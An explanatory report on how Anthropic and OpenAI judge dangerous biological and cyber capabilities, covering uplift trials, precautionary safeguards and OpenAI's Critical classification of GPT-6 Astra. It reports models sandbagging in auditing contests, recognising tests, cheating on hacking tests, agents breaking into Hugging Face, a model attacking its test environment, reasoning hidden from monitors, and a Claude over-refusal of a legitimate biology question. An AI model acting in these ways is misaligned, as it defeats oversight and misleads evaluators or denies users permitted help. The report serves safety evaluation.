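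The experts' comments were more informative than their ratings. They reported that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at high-level planning, but that its plans were optimistic and it changed them only when challenged. It rarely produced a new idea, and some of its quantities were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A benchmark with a fixed answer key would miss most of this, because the experts were judging how the model behaved over a long piece of work.

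Anthropic also tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, ran an exercise in which five teams, each made up of a biologist and a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

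Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. The experts kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. The exercise produced no uplift ratio because every team had the model. It measured how much specialist training still mattered under that condition.

### Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows how much judgement it can take to decide on safeguards from such evidence. The model's uplift was below the limit. According to the system card, which The Stack quotes, expert red-teamers noted "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They also found that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as an older model and could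 not complete them consistently.

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. *Primers • Claude 4* reports that the company considered 2.53 "sufficiently close" to 2.8 that it couldn't show this, although these results alone could have supported a claim that the model was still below the threshold. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections and called the step precautionary and provisional. It found that Sonnet 4 did not need them.

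In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company wasn't certain the model posed severe biological risks but hadn't ruled them out. Anthropic later gave the same reason for the stricter safeguards, saying that because its models' results were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out that they could help people with basic scientific training with biological weapons.

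In the trial, people wrote better plans with Opus 4. Anthropic still had to judge how dangerous a better plan was, how close to the limit was too close, and whether the experts' concerns outweighed the errors they saw. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how the company had got from its tests to its conclusion, and whether such tests measure the risk from amateurs. The trial alone can't answer these questions. But Anthropic only needed to find that its evidence of safety was too weak, not to prove that the model was dangerous. The evidence was too weak because the groups had 8 to 10 people and the uplift was 2.53.

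Anthropic would not have added protections if it had followed a fixed rule to add them only above 2.8. It was more cautious in this case because it treated the score as one of several inputs.

### ChatGPT agent: High without definitive evidence

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar choice with ChatGPT agent, which could research a question on the web, operate a browser and run code. When it introduced the *ChatGPT agent System Card* on 17 July 2025, OpenAI said it was treating the launch as High in biology and chemistry and had activated the safeguards for that level. It defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had chosen a precautionary approach.

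OpenAI's explanation clearly separates the evidence from the decision but gives readers little idea of how strong the evidence was. A company could truthfully say that it lacked definitive evidence whether it put the chance of the model being over the threshold at 5% or 80%. Anthropic had linked its decision to an uplift figure and a limit, whereas OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any score that led to its decision.

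The decision still meant that OpenAI had to meet the safeguard requirements for High, although it only suspected that the model belonged in that category and did not claim to have established this.

Anthropic decided on Opus 4 before the laboratory trial with 153 novices began, and OpenAI made its decision while the trial was under way. The trial's result doesn't show that either company was wrong. Both had asked whether they could rule out substantial help to a novice, and the trial doesn't rule it out, because its result is compatible with almost a threefold gain.

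### Opus 5.5: over one threshold, under the next

By September 2026, Anthropic routinely treated its leading models as over CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It was harder to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that the model's results were close to those of Mythos 5.1, and said that it had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered "disqualifying" in the earlier model. Anthropic had named four such weaknesses in Mythos 5.1: a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (overconfidence), and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

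These observed weaknesses bear directly on the threshold, because if a team needs a leading specialist to find the model's mistakes, the model has not replaced the specialist. Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, but their plans had large gaps, and they had to draw on their own knowledge to get useful answers.

Other evidence pointed the other way. In the crop disease exercise, generalists with the model nearly matched specialists. Frontier Design also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. In an exercise with that model, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 8.4 working days without it, a figure quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the next card. If those teams also had 16 hours, the model made them about four times as fast. But CB-2 is about supplying an insight that the team could never have had, which is different from saving time.

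Anthropic therefore had to judge how much weight to give each finding. It decided that the weaknesses outweighed the help, and that an exercise in defending crops provided only limited evidence about designing weapons. Both judgements are reasonable, but neither follows from a score. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on these failures in red-teaming. Anthropic relied on the same failures for Opus 5.5, so the observation applies there too.

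This makes the quality of the red-teaming very important, and Anthropic disclosed a flaw in it. The experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and the company said some of the weaknesses might be more pronounced in that version than in the one it sold. If so, part of the evidence that the model fell short came from testing a weaker version.

The definition of CB-2 matters as much as the evidence. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people develop new weapons, and in 2026 Anthropic changed it to whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and objected to a system card that described the change as a clarification. He is right that it is harder, because a model that gave skilled teams a great deal of help without replacing a leading specialist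 could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic reasons that the shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to new weapons, so a model that doesn't replace them leaves the obstacle in place. This holds only if a model can't help people get past the obstacle in another way, such as by letting a good team try many more designs.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with stronger protections than its finding required, as it had with Opus 4. The model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards restrict research that could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic had adopted them because of the Fable models' advanced abilities, although it concluded that those models were below CB-2.

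Two months later, Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. The estimated time to do the teams' work without the model had risen from 8.4 working days to 15. No report from these exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would reveal in advance when a model had overcome such weaknesses.

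### Acting before proof

The basic argument for acting early is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do far more harm than adding safeguards to a safe one. Suppose the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They would then be worth adding if the chance that the model was dangerous was more than 1 in 500. No uplift trial of a practical size could show that the chance was lower than that. A developer that waited for proof of danger would almost always add safeguards too late.

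The radio station WDBO reported on an Anthropic study of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The study described people trying to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts don't show that the models would have made the difference, but they are some evidence that people would seek this kind of help.

When safeguards are too cautious, they mainly hinder biologists. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on bede.im, compares several models' responses to a question about a method for preparing patients' samples for analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four models whose weights anyone can download answered, and a molecular biologist graded two of those answers above the one from Claude Opus 5. This was only one question, and the answers are not evidence that the open models would help with a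 weapon. But the example shows that a filter can turn away a legitimate user without keeping the information from anyone.

Companies can relax precautions of this kind. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its filters so that Fable 5 would block about 85% fewer biology requests. The filters continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. A company can correct an overcautious filter in weeks, but it can't take back dangerous help it has already given.

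A more serious objection is that developers can take precautions instead of finding out whether a model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic said it needed more detailed study to determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Sixteen months later, it still described its models as "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 abilities and said it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had them. In its card for Opus 5, it explained that the exact answer is "less consequential" once the safeguards are in place.

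The explanation makes sense for deciding whether to switch on a fixed set of protections, but less sense for deciding how strong they need to be. Anthropic gives the same CB-1 label to Sonnet 4.6 and the much more capable Mythos 5.1. If a novice is twice as likely to succeed with Mythos 5.1 as with Sonnet 4.6, a safeguard that stops 95% of attackers leaves twice as much risk. The public can't tell from the label whether the models are barely over the threshold, far over it or, conceivably, still under it.

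gentic.news argued that the same habit biases the findings at CB-2. A developer that has already added the extra safeguards gains nothing in safety by declaring that a model has crossed, and it can say "not crossed" for as long as nobody proves otherwise. The article proposed intermediate warning levels, which a developer would have to declare on weaker evidence. Google's Tracked Capability Levels already do something similar for weapons. More levels wouldn't remove the judgement, but they would make a company announce a change sooner.

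None of this makes the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent mistaken, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have taken a larger risk by waiting for proof before protecting the models. The objection is that they then left open whether each model was over the threshold. Once they had an estimate of how likely that was, they could have published it, along with what result would change their minds.

A precautionary classification can also give a false impression of what is protected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters introduced with Opus 4 did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 2026. During those eleven months, its models were classified as ASL-3, but contractors could use them without one of the main ASL-3 protections.

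## Experiments on whether a low score can be trusted

A developer that argues a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability needs to know the most the model can do. A test shows only what the model did with the tools, prompts and time the testers gave it, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

### What better tools and training add

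A model's performance on long tasks depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and feeds results back to it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model did more than twice as well on one automated test of AI research ability with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. If Anthropic had set a limit between the two results, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether the model exceeded it. Anthropic treated the result as one sign that models with highly effective scaffolds might be close to its threshold for automated research.

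Anthropic called that score exceptional, so a doubling isn't typical. But better tools and scaffolds also consistently raised scores in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). More computing can also change the results. In the hacking tests described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 only when both had more time.

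Developers have sometimes left out much simpler techniques. In October 2024, after its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Both are easy to use, and any serious attacker would try them. Anthropic thought that using them in the tests might have improved performance slightly.

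Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could plan to undermine safety checks. It had less confidence in the result because it found that it had elicited too little of the model's ability, and it had no other test of that ability ready. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz recommended assuming that future models have this ability. He would distrust a failure on such a test, because a model inclined to undermine the checks would also be inclined to fail the test deliberately.

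AISI had an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 for three working days, which Mowshowitz considered enough only for limited automated tests. If testers can't get a model to pass a capability test in three days, that is weak evidence that a determined user with three months would also fail.

### Deliberate underperformance

A sandbagging model might keep its score low however hard the testers worked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to find out whether testers could spot such a model.

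One team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3, and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The team could use the password to confirm that these two were still able to do well. The other three had no such training, but the team could give any of the five harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

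In the first round, the testers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second round, they had up to 80 more hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

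Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a higher score wasn't proof that a model had been holding back. But a developer making an inability argument only needs to know how well the model can do, not why it did badly before.

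Anthropic looked for sandbagging in its own dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness and any sign that the model had considered these. A researcher reviewed every transcript that the grader gave a sandbagging score above zero or marked as otherwise concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

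If the grader caught every case, finding none in 1,000 transcripts means, with 95% confidence, that the model openly sandbagged in less than about 0.3% of runs. If the grader caught only half, the limit would be about 0.6%. Neither limit covers underperformance that leaves no sign in the transcript.

Anthropic looked for silent underperformance by comparing checkpoints, because a model that began to sandbag partway through training might get worse at a task it had already learned. On eight of about 200 tasks, an earlier checkpoint's weaker runs scored higher than a later checkpoint's stronger runs.

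| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation for the lower scores |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | The tests were nearly saturated and open to shortcuts; even the weakest checkpoint did well |
| Three on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later checkpoints refused; the helpful-only version did not, and scored highly |
| One on hacking | A quirk of the model's behaviour that disappeared when the model had more room to work |
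| Two more on weapons | Not fully understood, but probably harmless variation |

The comparison would miss a model that had underperformed from the first checkpoint. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by these checks. It relies partly on the view that current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it in their reasoning. Mowshowitz expects this to stop being true just when sandbagging becomes most dangerous.

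Written reasoning seems to be becoming a less complete record of how models think. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI described tests in December 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra had to solve mathematics problems without writing out the steps. It solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. If models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, a search of 1,000 transcripts is less reassuring.

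### Ability and inclination

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers instructed it to. The result concerns the model's ability and the quality of the checks, but it doesn't show that Astra has ever chosen to underperform, because the testers had told it to.

AISI had drawn the same distinction earlier. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarised AISI's finding that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. AISI published that finding in December 2025, before developers released Astra and the other leading models of 2026.

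A joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research came closer to measuring inclination. In constructed scenarios, the researchers counted "covert actions", which included lying, withholding information, breaking rules and sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13.0% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Both rates fell below 0.5% after training against this behaviour. Because the rates combine several kinds of behaviour, they don't show how often the models sandbagged.

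Even a small tendency for models to hide dangerous abilities would weaken an inability argument. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 545 failed an easy test, and five of those (0.9%) were past the dangerous threshold. If one in ten of the dangerous models had hidden its ability, about 14 or 15 of the models that failed (2.6%) would have been dangerous. If half had done so, the share would have been about 9%. Nobody knows the true rate of hiding, and the evidence so far is compatible with zero.

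A test can also miss an ability that the model isn't trying to hide. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, leaving a model that fails the test but could still recover the knowledge. A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model to fail. An outsider who has only the published score can't distinguish either case from a real lack of ability.

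### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. But a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may still behave as it would elsewhere, and the 96% comes from a single test.

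Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes OpenAI's comparison of testing with real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied whether six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning mentioned that they were in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

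The models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested. Part of the reason may be that the models misunderstood what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The guesses weren't random, so harder cases might have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

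This was a test of conduct, but a capability test could go wrong in the same way. A model that interprets a virology question as a test of its caution might give a vague answer even when it could give a precise one. Its score would then understate its ability, even without any attempt to hide it.

Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested partly by examining its internal activity. According to Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down. Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently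 than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had tried to measure the effect directly. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and treated the difference in activity as a pattern representing awareness of being tested. With that pattern suppressed, the model was moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse in audits of its behavior, but its scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly. Suppressing patterns linked to refusal did not change those scores significantly either.

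The biology result is the most direct evidence that awareness of testing was not lowering Opus 4.6's capability scores, but the questions came from a general biology benchmark, not the dangerous-capability tests Anthropic uses under its policy. The method also removes only some of the awareness. In a separate test of conduct, the model almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but its internal activity still often suggested that it knew.

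### What the remedies can repair

Helpful-only models seem to work well against refusals, judging by the three weapons tasks that Opus 4.6's later checkpoints refused. But a model that doesn't refuse may still underperform. In the contest, training the sandbagging models not to refuse did not restore their hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that such training might even teach a model to underperform covertly if it addresses only open refusals.

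For now, the researchers recommend training a model on the test itself. This is the strongest of the remedies, but it requires correct demonstrations. A developer can provide them for questions about failed experiments, but not for designing a new kind of weapon, because it doesn't have a correct answer and has good reason not to look for one. Safer examples may not be an adequate substitute, since training the models on tasks where they had not been sandbagging did not bring out the hidden ability. The models in the contest may also have been unusually easy to fix, because they had learned a simple rule about a password and had no goals that would lead them to resist the training.

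Testing several checkpoints protects a developer from judging a model by an unusually weak version. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy tests, so it counted the best score any of them achieved. Testing more checkpoints doesn't help with a problem they all share, such as a poor scaffold.

Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. If a model were excellent at ordinary molecular biology but poor at virology, its developer should ask why. A sandbagging model could avoid this mismatch only by doing badly at useful work too, which customers would notice. The mismatch could also arise because the developer removed virology from the training data.

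Even after all these checks, a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The inability argument requires an upper bound, so a developer has to leave a margin above the score and explain why nobody could get the model past that margin.

The case for trusting a low score is strongest when the threat is a novice. Testers usually have better tools and more skill than a novice, so if they can't get dangerous help from the model even with training, a novice probably can't either. A model that held back from everyone would not help a novice anyway. The case is weaker for a state that can steal the model and spend months improving its scaffold. It is weakest when the threat is the model itself, because a model with harmful goals would have a reason to hide its ability in tests and use it later. Low scores alone can't rule this out, however good the elicitation.

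In some cases, a score isn't a reliable lower bound either, because the model has cheated. AISI found that all five models it checked had tried to cheat in hacking tests, without anyone prompting them to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched online for the answer, which can make them look more capable than they are. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

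For a single model, an inflated score mostly leads to unnecessary caution. It can do more harm when a developer compares a new model with the previous one. Suppose the old model solved 50% of the tasks without cheating and another 10% by cheating, while the new model solves 60% without cheating. Both models score 60%, so the developer would conclude that the new model is no more capable, although it can solve a fifth more tasks without cheating.

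## A case in cybersecurity: how OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was deciding whether a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the upper of its two thresholds for cybersecurity. Astra's perfect score on one of the main tests complicated the decision, because the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had never classed a model as Critical, and it had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only six months earlier.

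### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model at High

That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for programming and released on 5 February 2026. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but could not rule it out.

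OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into an attack), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. OpenAI matched one test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three thresholds.

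The new model's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was uneven. The two models tied on professional capture-the-flag exercises. On CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications with real flaws, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one completed eight.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test of consistency. But OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap of three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The gap on the simulated networks is more impressive, but a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in any of 16 attempts, so the passes don't show that it was reliable.

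OpenAI acknowledged that reaching all three thresholds was necessary but not sufficient for High. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and respond to an intruder. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer use the tests to rule High out.

The security company Irregular also tested the model, which failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks that require planning over many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* accordingly described High as "a conservative deployment posture". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful and presented the precautionary classification as a finding. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

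OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch after that. It assessed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High rather than Critical.

### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this view the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

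A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra's perfect score came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets a short description of each flaw, the code that fixed it, and debugging tools. It then tries to turn the flaw into progressively more powerful attacks, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands. The model has five attempts at each flaw and gets full marks if any of them reaches this highest level.

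Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Because the test allowed five attempts at each flaw, a model could score 100% without succeeding on every attempt. If a model succeeded in 60% of attempts on every flaw, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%.

OpenAI's more serious doubt was that Astra could have read about the flaws in training, since they were already public. In one task, Astra couldn't build a working attack from the 2023 flaw it was given. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control of the program. This was a real attack on the software being tested, but Astra's score included credit for something it had remembered.

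To address the doubt about contamination, OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two zero-day flaws in V8 and used them in its attacks. Memorization can't explain these results.

The newer version of the test still couldn't establish that Astra had reached the Critical level. Like the original, it gave the model a known flaw to start from, and all the flaws were in one piece of software. The two zero-days were better evidence, but Astra found them in a test designed to measure something else.

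OpenAI's experts did the work that came closest to the definition. They asked Astra to use previously unknown flaws to break into a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system, both well defended. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, access to the web and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that could work on parts of the problem at the same time.

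Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The adapted attack let Astra run commands on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox when someone opened a prepared web page. Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

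If the experts had stopped after 29 hours, they would have overstated Astra's ability, because the target was easier than they thought. The second attempt resolved this problem, so the browser result is the strongest piece of evidence for classing Astra as Critical.

Irregular's tests of Astra gave mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also solved nine of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench at least once, seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex solved none. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

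The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts described two. Irregular tested a wider range of targets, but Astra did not succeed against the best-defended ones. Astra had no connection to the public internet in Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI's experts gave it web access and let it work for days. An attacker with time and money would have conditions more like those at OpenAI, so the results from OpenAI's experts deserve more weight.

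OpenAI attributed its conclusion to its investigation as a whole and did not name a deciding test. It had set indicative thresholds for Critical in biology, but in its account of the hacking tests it specified no score at which Astra would count as Critical. The decision depended on judgement, as the company's policy allows. OpenAI was still more definite than it had been about GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that Astra had reached Critical, whereas it had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

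### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard of safeguards and security. The policy also requires OpenAI to add safeguards while developing a model it merely expects to reach that level. OpenAI had not yet published a Critical standard when Astra arrived.

By then OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the time, OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the Berkeley researchers' hacking test. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off as part of the test procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

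The break-in revealed a weakness in the policy. Testers turn safeguards off, so a capable model may face the fewest restrictions while it is being tested. But the policy requires safeguards throughout development only for models it classes as Critical, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model that way.

The table shows what OpenAI stopped that summer, drawn from its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

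| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | From immediately after the break-in; it soon restored a limited service, then reviewed the rest case by case | The break-in |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks | To strengthen its training systems after the break-in |
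| Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | From 7 August; a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August | Astra's possible Critical abilities |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To set stricter safety and security requirements and gather evidence about the models' behaviour |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | The same stricter requirements |

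OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of how much of this was due to the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The same day, it gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later it said it had paused training after the break-in to strengthen its systems, and did not mention Astra's abilities as a reason.

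The break-in therefore seems to explain the two-week pause better than the Critical threshold does. The only measure that clearly resulted from the 7 August finding was the suspension of Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements. The break-in and the finding probably both contributed to the delay of the largest run. If OpenAI would have paused training after the Hugging Face break-in even without the Critical finding, the pause is weak evidence that its rule for Critical models works.

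OpenAI continued much of the work, training and testing Astra where it could meet the new requirements and running smaller training experiments to study how its models behaved. It moved safety research to the new systems first. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

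### The restricted release

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it withheld the model's most advanced hacking abilities from most customers. A small group of testers got access to them first, and OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for security professionals whose identities OpenAI has checked.

The restriction greatly limits what people can do with the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a trial exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction also hinders defenders who don't have this access.

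OpenAI tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Without the filters around it, the model refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the set to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. Tests of the complete system matter more for the release. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

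OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack something on its own initiative. To test this, it added a tempting opportunity to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried it.

That is a large improvement, but Astra may also be better at recognising tests. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a further protection, OpenAI added a monitor to Astra's use of tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts. The monitor also checks actions as Astra takes them, not beforehand, so Astra could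 do some harm before the monitor stopped it.

### Whether the rule worked

On a favourable reading, the policy worked. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical. It suspended the work it considered unsafe, wrote stricter requirements, and restarted the largest run only after putting them in place. It then released the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted. OpenAI gave up time and computing power to do this while competing with other companies. According to Fortune, it had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the policy.

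OpenAI also kept slowing down when it thought it needed to. In November it said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. By then it had published early guidelines for safety cases that would come before large training runs.

On a less favourable reading, OpenAI applied its policy too loosely. The policy says "halt", but OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements. OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached that level. It therefore worked out its requirements while it had a valuable model waiting for release.

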